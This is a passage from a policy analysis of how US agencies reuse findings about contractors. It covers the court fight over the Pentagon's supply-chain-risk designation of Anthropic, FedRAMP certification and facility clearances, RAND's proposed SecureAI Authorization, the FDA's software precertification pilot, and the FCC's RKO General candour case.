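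The majority's reading of "any person", and of "manipulate" taken alone, is plainer, but Henderson's reading fits the statute's purpose better. Under her reading, the government could still use all its ordinary ways of refusing to buy a product that does not do what it wants.

### How far the rulings conflict

Both rulings can stand under the statutes. Katsas distinguished section 3252, which uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", and accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive. The government had taken the same position in early September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

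The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because both judges were explaining the same week's events. Their difference in scope explains part of the disagreement. Lin was also reviewing the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on defence contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The contract clause cannot explain those measures, since the Treasury had no use for autonomous weapons and a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic posed no danger to the military. For the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company, the majority's account of the motive is more plausible. Hegseth set his deadline over the clause two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he was demanding the clause from every AI supplier. But Michael cited the company's press statements in his case against it, so speech probably played some part in that exclusion too.

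The majority's view of urgency is less convincing. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the same court had held that a general appeal to national security was not enough. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice, but Hegseth could have sent Anthropic the evidence during the three days he gave it to consider his ultimatum.

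Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the provisional order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October no further action in the case since the permanent injunction.

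### How the surviving finding reaches contractors

As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government "only had to win once". The section 4713 designation was still in force in mid-November. It affects other companies mainly through FAR 52.204-30, a contract clause that forbids a contractor to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Agencies modify contracts to name Anthropic and ask contractors to certify that they do not use its products.

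It is far from clear what counts as performance of a contract. The National Law Review analysis discusses whether the clause covers a contractor's payroll or human resources software that runs on Claude, or a general office tool with Claude built in. Because a wrong certification is risky, some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether. That would give the Pentagon part of what Hegseth's unlawful ban was meant to achieve, without anyone ordering it. CCIA, a trade association, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

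### What each side meant by trust

The government told Lin that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Taken literally, this is a claim about honesty, that the company might secretly tamper with what it delivers. Nobody produced evidence of such tampering, and Anthropic had announced its restrictions, put them in writing and offered to leave.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a supplier whose product does any lawful task and whose managers never question an operation. There is a serious argument for this. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Officers planning an attack need to know that their tools will work, and voters can hold a Secretary of Defense to account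 but not a chief executive.

Amodei was asking the Pentagon to trust the developer's knowledge of where its own model fails. He told Michael that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and were not a comment on how the Pentagon runs its operations. That reasoning explains the ban on autonomous weapons well, but it only partly explains the surveillance ban, which also reflected Anthropic's view of what the law ought to forbid.

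Anthropic could have one of these qualities without the others. Its openness about the two bans was good evidence that it would not sabotage anyone, but it also convinced the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic would restrict its product. The surviving designation is almost irrelevant to an agency deciding whether to fund Anthropic's research or let staff summarize documents with Claude.

It is also unclear how Anthropic could fix the problem, whereas a debarred contractor can do so by reforming. The government has said it would still worry about hidden changes even if Anthropic accepted the clause.

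### Why the earlier approvals did not bind the Pentagon

Anthropic's security clearance in 2025 concerned whether the company could be given classified information, and the FedRAMP approval concerned whether the cloud service was secure. The $200 million agreement showed that one Pentagon office wanted to work with Anthropic on one programme, and the GSA deal made Claude available to agencies that wanted it. Nobody had asked whether the military could depend on a supplier that ruled out some lawful uses, because the Pentagon had accepted those terms until the autumn of 2025.

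The approvals did not legally bind Hegseth either. The two statutes required him to make findings about necessity and alternatives, which he could make about a company however many clearances it had. But the approvals did serve as evidence in the California case, where Lin treated two years of vetting and praise as a reason to disbelieve claims of distrust that arose within days of a public quarrel.

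Presumptive effect would have changed more, because Hegseth would have had to state and support what had changed since his own department cleared the company. He could have pointed to his new policy on lawful use and to the conversation about the operation. He could not have supported the claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, because the Pentagon's own technical staff could have told him it was impossible. He could still have bought from another company.

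## FedRAMP and facility clearances: approvals that other agencies reuse

Favourable findings seldom carry over from one federal agency to another. The main exceptions, which agencies routinely accept from one another, are approvals from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) and facility clearances. FedRAMP assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result. A facility clearance makes a company eligible to handle classified information. Anthropic already held both kinds of approval when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

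### How a cloud service gains certification

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up FedRAMP in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Cybersecurity* (2026). By law, FedRAMP covers cloud services that process unclassified information for agencies. That includes frontier models that agencies use as cloud services.

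On the traditional route, a provider documents how its service meets a long list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must hire an independent assessor to test those controls and find a sponsor, the first agency willing to use the service. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Playbook*, the sponsor reviews the assessment, has the provider fix problems, and grants an authorization to operate, which is an official's decision to accept the risk of running a system. FedRAMP's own staff then review the package, which can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

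The depth of the assessment depends on how much damage a breach could do. In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high impact levels with classes. Classes B, C and D roughly match the old levels, and Class A is for pilots. FedRAMP also renamed its authorizations "certifications" that month (FedRAMP, 2026), which makes them easier to distinguish from the authorizations that agencies issue.

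A certified provider must keep sending agencies security reports, including vulnerability scan results. If a report worries an agency so much that the agency would probably withdraw its own authorization, it must tell FedRAMP. Since July 2026 the programme's public marketplace has also marked services under a corrective action plan, so agencies can learn about problems they had not noticed themselves.

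### The presumption of adequacy

Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, the security assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". This presumption covers only the adequacy of the assessment. An agency may still decide that the service does not suit it, and the provision does not require it to use the service.

Each agency also remains responsible for the security of its own systems. The agency's head may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the certification. An agency may also find the material wholly or substantially deficient, but it must record its reasons.

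FedRAMP (2026) turns the presumption into a rule. Since 4 July 2026, agencies may not demand extra material from a certified provider unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The rule does not require FedRAMP's approval, and agencies can still ask the provider to clarify what it has already submitted.

Suppose an agency wants a certified chatbot to help its staff draft letters about benefits. FedRAMP tells agencies not to authorize the chatbot by itself. They should authorize their own information system, of which the chatbot is one part. Officials at the agency would:

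1. check that the planned use falls within the certification, and read the package
2. decide whether the service suits the information, the task and the agency's tolerance for risk
3. set up logins, monitoring, data protection and connections to other software
4. document and sign the agency's own authorization, and send FedRAMP a copy
5. keep reading the provider's security reports for as long as the agency uses the service.

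Some of the security and privacy review can come after the purchase. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) told providers to be ready to supply security and privacy documents after winning a contract, so that the department could decide whether they may operate in its environment.

Two agencies can therefore read the same package and reach opposite decisions without either disputing the assessment.

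Congress enacted the FedRAMP provisions, including the statutory presumption, for five years, so they lapse on 23 December 2027 unless it renews them. The programme ran under OMB policy for over a decade before the statute and could probably do so again, but the presumption would no longer have the force of law.

### How much agencies have reused

GAO surveyed 24 large agencies and found that they had granted 390 authorizations through FedRAMP as of June 2017 and 926 as of July 2019. The total had grown another 60% by 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), which implies nearly 1,500. Several agencies can authorize the same service, so the number of services is much smaller, at a little more than 350 in the programme's first 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025).

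Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough average of four agencies per service, since the two counts come from different dates. This suggests that a typical assessment saved several agencies from starting afresh but served far less than the whole government. Outsiders can no longer easily follow the trend because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in July 2026.

The dollar savings from reuse are hard to estimate because agencies and providers used different methods to calculate their costs. According to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), most agencies that reported costs gave figures between $69,000 and $400,000 for an authorization, with a few as low as $12,000 and one as high as $706,000. Two small providers spent between $367,000 and $3 million on upgrading their infrastructure.

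The expense also keeps some services out of FedRAMP. Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO they had trouble finding authorized services, and 11 of those agencies had abandoned or significantly delayed purchases because a vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The housing department was partway through buying from an authorized vendor when the vendor dropped its authorization because it cost too much to maintain. According to GAO, FedRAMP covered less than 1% of commercially available cloud services. Companies can choose whether to seek authorization, but those that don't can lose federal business.

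In the 2019 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and one of them used 90. GAO counted nine such agencies in its 2024 audit.

Other agencies have used the programme but repeated its work. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* reports that auditors have faulted agencies for following older processes or failing to adopt the shared one properly, but it does not give a number. FedRAMP cannot enforce its rules, so compliance depends on OMB, inspectors general and GAO finding problems later.

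Agencies have also done too little after authorizing a service. GAO's 2026 cybersecurity audit examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review what the provider sent them. MeriTalk reported that a council of inspectors general found recurring weaknesses in cloud security across 35 oversight reports from 2014 to 2024. Neither review shows that reuse caused these weaknesses, but an official who reuses an existing assessment may assume that someone else is reviewing the monthly scans.

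### FedRAMP 20x and the fast track for AI

In March 2025 the GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers can now apply to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor. They supply evidence for a set of "key security indicators" instead of describing every control at length, and software can check much of that evidence continuously. The GSA aims to automate more than 80% of the checks, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026).

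Approvals have become faster. At the start of fiscal year 2025, final authorization took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. By June 2025, FedRAMP was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorization and had authorized 104 services that fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025). The 20x redesign cannot explain those figures, because its first approvals came only in late July. The 30 days also exclude the time providers spent preparing their submissions.

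The first 20x pilot attracted 26 complete submissions, twice as many as staff reviewed during that phase (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*). A second pilot tested the moderate level. In June 2026, FedRAMP announced that 20x was open to providers generally (*Propelling Change*, 2026). The AI company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in early November (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Class D was still being planned, with pilot requirements out for comment since October, so a service that handles the most sensitive unclassified data has to take the older route.

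FedRAMP has reviewed priority AI services earlier since August 2025, when it published criteria for choosing them. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later and aimed to qualify some AI services within two months. The indicators concern cloud security, whether the service is a chatbot or a payroll system.

Agencies have been slower to adapt than providers. In May 2026 FedTech reported that most had not yet reviewed a 20x package and many were unsure what to do with one. They are supposed to move to 20x by September 2027, three months before the presumption of adequacy expires.

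Dropping the sponsor removes an obstacle for small companies, but it also removes a check. Under the older route, the first agency to vouch for a service was going to use it, and would suffer if the assessment was wrong. A 20x certification comes from an office that may never use the service. It is therefore more important that each later agency read the package carefully, but many are still learning how.

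### Facility clearances

A facility clearance is a finding about a company. A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program, which gives contractors one set of rules for protecting classified information in place of separate rules from each agency. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles clearances for the Pentagon and more than 30 other agencies.

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that it needs access to classified information. The company must be organized under American law and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, and neither it nor its key managers may be barred from federal contracts. A company can therefore lose its clearance, as well as new awards, because of a debarment.

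Investigators then look at the people in charge. The senior manager, the chair of the board, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors usually don't need one if the board formally excludes them from classified matters.

The company also has to disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, so that officials can judge whether a foreign interest could gain access to classified information or disrupt classified work. A foreign-owned company may still qualify if the owner is shut out of classified matters or if cleared American citizens hold the owner's voting rights. This part of the process could matter a good deal to AI developers, which raise money around the world. When Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's recommended security measures for AI developers with five existing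 sets of standards, they found no detailed standard for some measures, including investor vetting.

Agencies in the programme generally accept one another's clearances at the same or a lower level without repeating the investigation. This works because each agency needs to know whether the company can be trusted to protect information of a given sensitivity, and that depends little on what the information is about.

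A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to classified information but does not entitle it to any. An agency can withhold information from a cleared company that has no need to know it, and especially sensitive programmes add their own requirements. Some foreign-owned companies also need a separate finding that giving them Top Secret or similarly sensitive material serves the national interest. A company needs further approvals to store classified documents or to run classified computer systems on its premises. If damaging information emerges, the office that granted the clearance can suspend the company's eligibility for new classified work or revoke the clearance.

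### Questions that neither approval answers

A FedRAMP package shows how a provider protects the data that agencies put into its service, but not how often a model invents facts, whether it treats applicants fairly, or whether it will help someone plan an attack. The chatbot that drafts benefits letters could hold a Class C certification and still give claimants the wrong deadline, because FedRAMP does not assess whether its answers are accurate.

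The agency is supposed to consider suitability when it authorizes its own system, but that review is mainly about security. An official can conclude that the chatbot will not leak claimants' records and still not know whether its letters are accurate. The model may never be tested on the agency's work unless the agency does so itself, perhaps when choosing a supplier.

Honesty in safety reporting also falls largely outside both approvals. Clearance officials consider a company's record of integrity and would count a fraud conviction against it, but they do not check its published safety tests against its internal results. A developer could omit an embarrassing test from a public report and still protect classified documents well. FedRAMP relies on accurate reports from providers, but these cover vulnerabilities and security incidents, not the model's behaviour.

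The assessment has a gap even on security. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services without the full set of federal controls applying to the systems the developers use to build those models. The assessment might therefore miss tampering that occurs during a model's development.

### RAND's plan to authorize AI developers

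Mitch and colleagues sketched an extension of FedRAMP, called SecureAI Authorization, to close that gap. OMB would create it through a policy memorandum, and the FAR Council would add a contract clause requiring authorization for AI systems that agencies buy. A new office within FedRAMP would set the requirements and decide on each application. A board above that office, made up of senior technology officials from the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and other departments, would set policy and settle disputes.

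The developer would choose its own assessor from those the programme had accredited. The tests would mostly concern theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering and hostile manipulation. RAND has a separate five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights, and the plan's three tiers of data sensitivity draw on it:

| Tier | Example of data the model would handle | Protection required on RAND's scale |
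|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure security data | Level 4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret intelligence or military data | Level 5 |

An authorization might last two years. During that time the developer would report security incidents, scan for vulnerabilities, undergo audits and have its security reassessed after any major change to a model. If it failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work, revoke the authorization and alert other agencies that used its models.

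Mitch and colleagues rated the plan "medium" for security, likely compliance and burden on industry. Its main attraction is speed, since it builds on existing purchasing rules and would not have to wait for Congress. But developers could stay out or seek only the lowest tier, which is the plan's main weakness. Mitch and colleagues also warned that the government might lack the expertise to keep the requirements current, and that companies might treat them as a checklist and do the minimum. The NIST standards that the plan would ideally use did not yet exist.

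FedRAMP's statute covers only unclassified information, so the High tier, and probably part of the Moderate tier, would need a different legal basis. The claim that the programme could start without Congress is therefore most likely to hold for the Low tier.

The High tier may also require more than developers can deliver. Mitch and colleagues wrote that nobody had deployed confidential computing, a hardware technique that shields a model's weights while it runs, at the scale frontier models require. Yet the Pentagon has already used Claude in sensitive operations. If officials enforced Level 5 strictly, they might have to withdraw models the military depends on. More likely they would grant exceptions, as the Pentagon did for BP's aviation fuel.

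The plan would also change who makes the final decision. Under FedRAMP, the central office certifies the service and each agency authorizes its own use. In the plan by Mitch and colleagues, the central office would grant the authorization to operate, and agencies could then contract for the model and use it. That would save agencies work, but an office that has tested how well a developer guards its weights knows little about whether the model should answer questions from veterans. It would be safer for the office to certify only the developer's security and for each agency to authorize its own use.

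## The FDA's precertification pilot: judging the developer in place of the product

FedRAMP and facility clearances let agencies reuse findings about security. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ran a more ambitious pilot from July 2017 to September 2022. It explored whether a favourable finding about a software company could replace part of the FDA's review of the company's products, or all of it for lower-risk products. The FDA ended the pilot after concluding that it could not practically run such a programme under existing law.

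### Software that changes faster than the review

Software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a medical device, even if it is just a phone app. Under a framework Congress set up in 1976, the FDA sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. The maker of a moderate-risk device often files a "510(k)", which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, the maker can file a "De Novo" request, and the FDA then creates a new classification with its own rules. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

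After a device goes on sale, its maker may have to file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use. This is difficult for software, the FDA explained in *Software Precertification Program: Working Model* (2019), because developers change their products every few weeks or months, whereas hardware makers do so every few months or years. Reviewers also learn too little from examining the code alone, partly because software often affects patients indirectly.

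The FDA therefore proposed to look at the developer first. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted FDA official O'Leary as saying the agency aimed to use what it could learn "about an organization, rather than just about a product".

### How precertification would have worked

A company would first choose which part to put forward for inspection, such as one business unit. The FDA allowed this because the units of a large company can differ considerably in culture and methods. The rule is sensible, but it also lets a company choose its best unit.

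The FDA would then judge that unit against five "excellence principles":

- product quality, in developing, testing and maintaining software
- patient safety, as a critical factor in every decision
- clinical responsibility, which includes sound clinical evaluation and clear labelling
- cybersecurity responsibility, which includes dealing with problems before they cause harm
- a proactive culture, in which the company watches how people use its products and learns from it.

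The appraisal would take two to five days. FDA staff would talk to the people who build the software and look for evidence that their methods worked. The FDA did not intend the appraisal as an audit. Each company could choose its own performance measures. Examples in the working model included the number of old bugs that return after an update and the ratio of positive to negative user sentiment after a new feature. An app could score well on user sentiment while giving people bad medical advice.

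A company that passed would receive one of two levels of precertification. Level 1 was for companies with a limited track record, including some that had never sold a medical device. Level 2 required a proven record of developing and maintaining products. The level and the risk of the software together determined how much review a product would get:

| What the software does | New product | Major change | Minor change |
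|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | No review |
| Guides care for a critical condition, or diagnoses or treats a serious one | Streamlined review | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review |
| Informs care for a critical condition, guides care for a serious one, or diagnoses or treats a non-serious one | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
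| Informs care for a serious or non-serious condition, or guides care for a non-serious one | No review | No review | No review |

A Level 2 company could therefore have made a major change to software that diagnoses a serious disease without asking the FDA first. The scheme also required each product to have a stated medical purpose, because the purpose determined the risk. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, so a regulator could not easily place it in such a table.

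Streamlined review would have dropped the documents normally used as indirect evidence of a well-run development process, because the appraisal would already have covered that process. Reviewers would still have examined the clinical algorithm, clinical data, product-specific hazards, cybersecurity and labelling.

After launch, the company would monitor the product and share with the FDA its analyses of health outcomes, users' experience, and the software's accuracy, reliability and security. In the working model's example, the maker of a program that helps radiologists detect disease notices that radiologists are rejecting more of the program's findings, traces the problem to a defect and issues an update. The FDA sees that the trend has been corrected, which counts in favour of keeping the company's precertification. The FDA planned to look mainly at trends and summaries, so it would have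 relied on the company to analyse the raw data honestly.

Precertification could also effectively lapse, because a merger, a major reorganization, a move into a new field of medicine, a recurring safety problem or repeated failures in streamlined review could each trigger another appraisal. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, one of the pilot companies, in January 2021. If Fitbit had been precertified, the FDA might have had to appraise it again.

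### The nine pilot companies

The FDA announced the pilot's participants in September 2017: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Applied Clinical Trials reported that more than 100 companies had applied.

The limit of nine came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Stopping at nine let the FDA avoid that step but kept its sample tiny.

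The nine participants included technology firms, drug companies and a non-profit organization, but the research article *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health Technologies* criticized the selection as weighted towards large corporations. It argued that such programmes should prioritize small and medium-sized companies because they produce many of the innovations. All nine had also volunteered to let the FDA examine their methods, which a badly run company is unlikely to do. The FDA therefore had little chance to see whether its appraisal could distinguish bad developers from good ones.

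### How the FDA compared the two routes

In *Software Precertification Program: 2019 Test Plan* (2019), the FDA planned to apply both the new route and ordinary review to the same products and see whether the two gave reviewers an equally good basis for a decision. It did not plan to precertify any company during the tests, and every real application still went through ordinary review.

The first tests used software that the FDA had already reviewed. Staff took the product-specific parts of an old application and added a mock appraisal summary, written from public comments and visits to the pilot companies. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from this package. The FDA reported in mid-2019 that they generally said they could.

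This was a weak test because the summary did not come from an appraisal of the company whose product the reviewers were judging. They were in effect being asked whether a good appraisal would satisfy them if they had one. The FDA was more cautious in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). It found that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was precertified, without being expected to investigate the basis for it, or a detailed report they could examine. Short summaries worked worst because they raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal.

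That result is useful well beyond medicine. A short summary doesn't give an official enough information to weigh as evidence, but it can raise doubts about accepting the finding automatically.

The second set of tests used new applications. FDA teams appraised companies over three or four days, and the companies filed their ordinary, complete applications. Staff then hid parts of each application and gave the rest to an independent review team, along with the appraisal results. If the team could not reach a decision, it could ask to see particular hidden parts. The FDA based its official decision on the complete application.

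In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the appraisals gave reviewers helpful context. But reviewers varied in which hidden documents they needed to reach a result comparable to that of ordinary review. They also needed the documents that connected a product's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance.

It is hard to tell how much these results show, because the FDA did not report the number of products, either in its updates or in its final report. It wrote only that "few devices" had been available.

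### What the companies supplied

Companies showed the FDA how they built software, which measures they tracked and how they used those measures in decisions. The FDA combined this material with suggestions from a public workshop, written comments and published research, and identified 250 indicators and metrics. It sorted them into nine categories:

- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and how consistently people used the product
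- regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work
- releases
- rollbacks, in which a developer withdraws an update and restores the earlier version
- services
- security.

Most of these describe how well a company runs its software. In 2020 the FDA reported that it had found many measures of users' experience and product performance, and some showing that companies dealt with safety risks promptly. It had more trouble finding measures of whether the products improved health. *Open challenges in developing digital therapeutics in the United States* raised a similar doubt from outside the agency, describing good data collection and the modelling of patients' outcomes as difficult research problems.

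The FDA could not make the companies supply more than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop a consistent method from it.

### Whether a good company makes a safe product

The scheme depended on a connection between the quality of a company and the quality of its products, which the FDA treated as a hypothesis in its test plan. If excellence in the organization was highly correlated with excellence in designing, developing and testing an individual product, that would support using appraisals of the company as part of the evidence for approval.

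The FDA reported no such correlation, and the pilot could hardly have measured one. Doing so would have required good and bad developers, a consistent way to score them, and records of how patients fared with their products. The pilot had only nine willing companies and a comparison of how reviewers reached decisions. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria because the FDA had not wanted to settle the design too soon. The FDA conceded in its final report that these appraisals' results were less specific than regulators would need.

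In the pilot, the FDA learned more about a developer from measures showing that its methods worked over time than from its written procedures. The agency found that it could do much of the appraisal remotely. It also concluded that it could consider some information about a company's development process once and apply it to several products.

But the FDA could not identify any group of low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Appraisals also could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and the FDA thought those reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk ones. Even a well-run company can build a program that misses a disease in some patients, and only a test on such patients would reveal the flaw.

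The FDA ended its five-year pilot without strong enough evidence to let a finding about a company replace a test of its product. It remains plausible that better companies tend to make safer software. Anyone proposing the same substitution for frontier AI would have to supply the missing evidence, and would have even fewer companies to study.

### The senators' objections and the limits of the law

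Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned the pilot in October 2018. According to MedTech Dive, they objected that it focused on standards for building software and on data collected after sale in order to shorten or remove premarket review. They also asked which laws authorized the FDA to do this. An FDA spokesperson answered that the agency remained committed to oversight that ensures safe and effective products.

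The FDA addressed the question of its authority in *Software Precertification Program: Regulatory Framework* (January 2019). It would use the De Novo process, and a company would supply some of the required information during its appraisal and the rest in a shorter application. Together, these would give the FDA everything the law required. The agency stressed in the working model that precertified companies' products would have to meet the same statutory standards as any others.

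The FDA replied to the senators in June 2019, describing precertification as critical to smart oversight of a fast-changing field. The senators were not satisfied, and in October they published the reply and sent a second letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight*, 2019). MedTech Dive counted 18 questions in the second letter, including some on the use of the De Novo process and the value of the data companies would collect after launch.

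The senators turned out to be right to worry about the De Novo process. When the FDA classifies a new type of device through De Novo, it sets "special controls", which are safety requirements for that type. If it had written parts of the appraisal into those controls, they would also have applied to any competitor that later claimed its device was equivalent, even if the competitor had not joined the pilot. The FDA therefore could not test its approach on a broad range of products or limit the legal consequences to the companies that had volunteered.

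In its final report, the FDA called for new legislation, which it said could supplement the existing routes to market without replacing them. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, called the pilot "The Little Engine That Couldn't (Yet)" in *Digital Health Precertification*, and he too thought the idea deserved another attempt with more support from Congress.

### Approving changes in advance

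In December 2022, three months after the final report, Congress addressed the problem of changing software by a different method. It added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" when it reviews a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without filing again for each one.

In its December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells an AI program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals if the new version detects at least as many strokes on a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. The company could not use the plan to make the program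 diagnose tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

These plans solve much of the problem that led to the pilot, because a developer can update its software quickly once the FDA has reviewed how the developer will check the changes. But the approval covers only one product. If the developer builds a second program, it has to show the FDA that this one works too, however well it managed the first.

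A similar plan could work for routine updates to a frontier model, such as retraining it to resist a newly discovered attack. It would be less useful for the developer's next model, whose abilities nobody can fully list in advance.

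## RKO General: when unfitness for one broadcast licence was carried to others

The FDA's pilot concerned favourable findings, whereas the RKO General case concerned an adverse one. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, found the broadcaster unfit to run a television station in Boston, and for that reason also refused to renew its licences in Los Angeles and New York. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Boston decision in 1981 but sent the other two back to the FCC.

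### Character before 1980

The Communications Act requires applicants for a station licence or renewal to give the FCC the facts it asks for about their citizenship, character and other qualifications. For many years the FCC had no express policy on what counted as bad character. It considered a wide range of factors and sometimes reached inconsistent results, as Judge Garland (2000) explained in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

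One inconsistency was that the FCC seemed to treat misconduct by corporate owners more leniently than misconduct by individual owners. Judge Mikva (1981), in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, found it hard to see a legitimate reason for this. The FCC reasoned that a corporation can often cure its misconduct by replacing its managers, whereas an individual may not change so easily.

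### General Tire's misconduct and RKO's silence

The General Tire & Rubber Company owned all of RKO. In 1965, RKO applied to renew its licence for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles, and a rival applied for the same channel. The rival accused RKO of reciprocal trading, in which General Tire bought goods from other companies and expected them to advertise on RKO's stations in return. Other rivals then challenged RKO's licence for WNAC-TV in Boston. To avoid trying the same allegations repeatedly, the FCC made the renewals in Los Angeles and New York depend on the Boston case.

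In December 1975 one of the Boston challengers alleged that General Tire had bribed foreign officials and kept secret accounts, and asked the FCC to reopen the record. RKO answered the next month that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had been asking General Tire about its overseas operations for months. General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings in February 1976, but RKO did not tell the FCC until May. General Tire settled with the SEC and had to investigate itself. In July 1977 it published a report admitting to bribery and fraud abroad and to secret cash funds for political contributions at home.

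In June 1980 the FCC disqualified RKO in Boston on three separate grounds: reciprocal trading, false financial reports and lack of candour. It treated General Tire's other misconduct as adding weight to each. On the same day it disqualified RKO in Los Angeles and New York on the basis of the Boston decision. It also ordered hearings on RKO's thirteen other stations but postponed them until the courts had ruled.

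### What the D.C. Circuit upheld

Mikva rejected the first two grounds. The reciprocal trading took place in the early 1960s, when the law on it was unsettled, and the FCC had decided in the Los Angeles case that much the same conduct was not disqualifying. The FCC could ban the practice in future, but it could not apply the new standard to conduct that had ended almost fifteen years earlier. Mikva also doubted that such old conduct could predict how RKO would behave.

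The financial reports were inaccurate, but RKO swore that it had not meant to mislead anyone. The FCC rejected its sworn statements without a hearing. Whether a company lied depends on what its officials knew and intended, and Mikva held that the FCC could not settle that without hearing witnesses.

The remaining issue was candour. The FCC's rules required applicants to report, within thirty days, any substantial change in facts that might affect its decision. RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct and had misled nobody. Mikva answered that the problem was RKO's omissions, and that a willingness to deceive a regulator matters even if the deception fails. The FCC had more than 10,000 stations to license and could not investigate them all, so it had to rely on what they told it.

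Mikva also thought it did not matter whether RKO was protecting its parent, General Tire, or General Tire was withholding information from RKO, because the FCC did not get the information either way. If a licensing body followed his reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse an incomplete safety report by showing that its parent company had withheld the facts.

RKO had not received a formal hearing on candour either, and Mikva called this the company's most persuasive objection. He upheld the finding because the FCC could see the omissions by comparing RKO's earlier filings with its later admissions, much as a judge can punish contempt committed in the courtroom. He set three conditions for making such a finding again without a formal hearing: the misconduct must happen in front of the agency and be undeniable, the company must know the accusation, and it must have a chance to answer.

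### Why the Boston finding did not settle the other licences

The Boston ruling was hard to extend to RKO's other licences because its basis was narrow. RKO had withheld facts from the FCC in the Boston case, and the FCC could rule on that without a hearing only because it had seen it directly. It had seen no similar conduct in the Los Angeles or New York cases, and it had not warned RKO that candour in Boston would decide them. It had tied the Los Angeles case to Boston only on the question of reciprocal trading, and the New York case only on the issues already listed for the Boston hearing, which did not include candour.

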